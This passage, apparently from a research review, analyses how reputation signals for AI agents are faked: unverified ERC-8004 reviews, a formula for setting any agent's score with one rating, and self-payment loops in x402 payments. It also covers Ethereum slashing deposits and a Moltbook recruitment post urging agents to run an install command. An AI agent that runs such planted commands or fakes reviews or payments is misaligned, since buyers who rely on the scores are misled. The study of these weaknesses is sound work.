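The reviews were even less informative, since at least 98.7% on each network had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get round this by opening a new wallet. In the first draft, an agent had to authorise a client before the client could leave feedback, but the deployed version lets almost anyone rate any agent.

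Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets received their first money from the same source. This doesn't prove common ownership, since a company that sets up wallets for its customers would produce the same pattern. But the largest groups also gave the same scores and labels to long lists of agents, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

The basic score is a plain average, and the registry accepts almost any number as a rating. An agent with *n* ratings that average *m* can be pushed to any target τ with a single rating of

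(n + 1)τ − nm

The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would reduce its score to zero. Limiting ratings to a scale of 0 to 100 would prevent this but would not stop score inflation, because a single rating of 100 would still lift the median agent's score above 90.

A good score therefore costs a cheat less than a cent on Base, but the separation condition requires a signal to cost more than the cheat could gain from it. The median agent for which Xiong and colleagues could trace payments had received only 70 cents, but even that is 259 times the cost of a fake review. These small sums may be the main reason fake reviews have not done more damage. *AgentValve* (2026) warns that nothing in the registry limits how much a buyer risks by relying on a score, so the possible losses will grow if agents start to handle larger payments.

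### Many names under one owner

On Ethereum, 1% of the wallets with agents held 58.5% of the agents. The figure was 54.9% on Base and 12.1% on BNB Smart Chain. Some of this concentration is harmless. One platform on Base registered 6,975 identities and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses, and others register an identity for each service they already run.

An agent can also have several names without anyone intending to deceive. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* describes its developer's agent, which has a separate identity and score on each of three networks, with no proof on the blockchain that they belong together. This prevents an honest owner from using a good record on one network to help on the next, and it lets a dishonest owner start afresh without having to hide anything.

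An owner can also acquire a good reputation without earning it. The later version of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* makes each agent's identity a transferable token and attaches reviews to that identity. A buyer could take over an agent's reviews and run a different program under the same identity.

The registries have kept growing, though it is hard to tell how fast. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 386,665 identities on 26 networks on 3 August 2026. Their count for Base was about 10,000 lower than Xiong and colleagues' count in May, so the two studies evidently use different methods. BNB Smart Chain had 62% of the identities and 2% of the reviews, while Base had 10% of the identities and 79% of the reviews.

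### Payments that cost almost nothing to fake

A payment may be better evidence than a review, because the payer gives up money. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this using 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million in total, made on Base in the 280 days up to 23 June 2026. They traced the money that funded each payer and the money that left each recipient, and sorted the payments into three groups.

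| Type of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: to the same wallet, or within a closed loop | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal: between wallets in a linked group | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Not linked to the payer | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Real trade totalled between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The lower figure includes only payments shown to have gone from an unlinked payer to a service in Coinbase's public catalogue. The upper figure assumes that every internal payment reflected some real demand outside the blockchain. The catalogue listed 25,163 services on Base, but these belonged to 811 recipients, only 249 of which had ever earned at least $10.

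Three wallets made about a fifth of all the payments, almost all to themselves, and stopped within two seconds of each other. Another operator sent 31.6 million payments from its own fleet of wallets to its own account, then returned 98% of the money to the wallet that had funded the fleet. It spent a net $6,917, or about a fiftieth of a cent per payment. Facilitators covered the network fees. Public rankings listed services by number of payments, so operators had a reason to inflate the count.

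The payer gets such a payment back, even though it looks like a burned cost from the outside. It therefore reveals very little about the payer, just as a donation would reveal little about a worshipper if the church quietly returned it.

On 1 January 2026, the largest facilitator began charging for each payment. Daily payments fell by about 684,000, the largest lasting drop in the period. The small fee seems to have deterred much fake activity. However, some of the fleets shut down in the same weeks, and Ling and colleagues do not separate the two effects.

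Jin and colleagues counted 11.6 million x402 payments on Base in the 30 days before their August census, worth $639,049 in total, or an average of 5.5 cents each. They found five sellers for every buyer, which they interpret as a broad range of sellers. Their method confirms that money moved, but not that buyers and sellers had different owners.

### Ethereum's forfeitable deposits

Software operators have put much larger sums at risk on Ethereum itself. Since December 2020, they have deposited at least 32 ether for each validator, a program that proposes new blocks for the blockchain and votes on blocks proposed by other validators. If a validator signs two conflicting blocks or votes, the network destroys part of its deposit and expels the validator, a penalty called slashing. A validator that merely goes offline normally loses far less.

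The rules address two problems from earlier sections. An operator with 100 validators needs 100 deposits, so one payment can't cover many copies. The penalty also grows with the number of validators caught at around the same time, so an attack that needs many validators costs far more per validator than an isolated mistake. A lone offender loses a small part of its deposit, but validators with a third of all the deposits would lose everything if they broke the rules together.

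The number of slashed validators doesn't by itself show how many were attacks and how many were errors, because the blockchain records the conflicting signatures but not the reason for them. An operator that runs the same validator on a main machine and a backup at the same time can sign two conflicting votes by accident.

A low count could mean that deposits deter attacks, or that hardly anyone wanted to attack anyway.

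Ethereum's rules for seizing deposits may not carry over to agents that sell services. On Ethereum, two conflicting signatures prove the offence and any computer can check them, but a client who receives a bad translation has no such proof. Agents' software is also less mature. Jin and colleagues found developers' reports of services that delivered work after a payment had failed, and of one that refused a valid payment. A contract that automatically seized deposits would punish some of these bugs as if they were fraud.

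### A religion on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Within days, some agents were posting about a religion called Crustafarianism. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), an early analysis of the site, found groups of posts that shared phrases such as "holy completion, infinite context, eternal prompt, amen", along with sermons, testimonials and disputes over doctrine. Sermons like these are cheap talk unless the agents posting them give something up, even if the posts resemble the religious life of a human community.

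Joining seems to have taken the agents almost no effort. *Mind Viruses* (2026) reproduces a recruitment post that urged agents to spread the "Clawspel" and gave a one-line command to install a software package. An agent that intended to cheat its fellow members could run the command as easily as a sincere one. Opening an account on Moltbook was no harder. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports that an agent needed only an access key and that a link to a human operator was optional. The site's front page reported over 2.8 million agents but only about 1.5 million posts, so nearly half of the agents, if not more, had never posted.

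The religion also spread less between agents than its fame suggests. *Mind Viruses* searched for posts that passed on the installation command and found fewer than ten from other agents. It concludes that probably no self-spreading idea succeeded on Moltbook, despite several attempts, and that some of the religion's reach may have come from human operators interested in its website.

It is unclear how much of the religious talk came from people's prompts. Each agent on Moltbook has an owner who can tell it what to write, although *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes the site as having no human users in the loop. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz on an exposed Moltbook database with millions of access keys. The report called the site a network "Any Human Can Control". *Let There Be Claws* leaves open whether the religious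 language came from prompts, from agents imitating one another, or both.

It is also unknown whether membership changed how agents behaved. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents on the site for a month and found that they adopted the norms of the communities they posted in, objected when others broke them, and drifted away from their stated personas. Those findings concern the whole site. Agents that copy the tone of a forum would pick up religious language in a religious forum without becoming any more honest. To find out whether the religion did more than change their language, a researcher would have to compare how members and similar non-members treat a partner they could cheat.

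### What live systems add to experiments

Gossip worked well in the experiments on language models, where researchers gave each agent one identity and made sure that every review came from someone who had dealt with the agent. On the live registries, owners created identities by the thousand, which was the first weakness people exploited and one that experiments with fixed identities don't test. Almost no review on those registries came with evidence of a transaction.

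It is much harder to tell from live data who made a decision. A blockchain records that one wallet paid another, but not whether the seller delivered anything or whether an agent or its owner chose to pay. Ling and colleagues found that payers of advertised services mostly followed a daily rhythm, while the fleets of linked wallets paid at an almost constant rate around the clock. The daily rhythm suggests that people chose to make many of the more genuine purchases, so those purchases are weaker evidence about what agents do by themselves.

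These markets also can't show whether deposits keep agents honest, because the agents that do the work don't yet post any. An escrow service could test this by requiring a deposit on a random half of its jobs. It would need to compare the quality of the work in the two halves and count the honest agents that turned down jobs because of the deposit.
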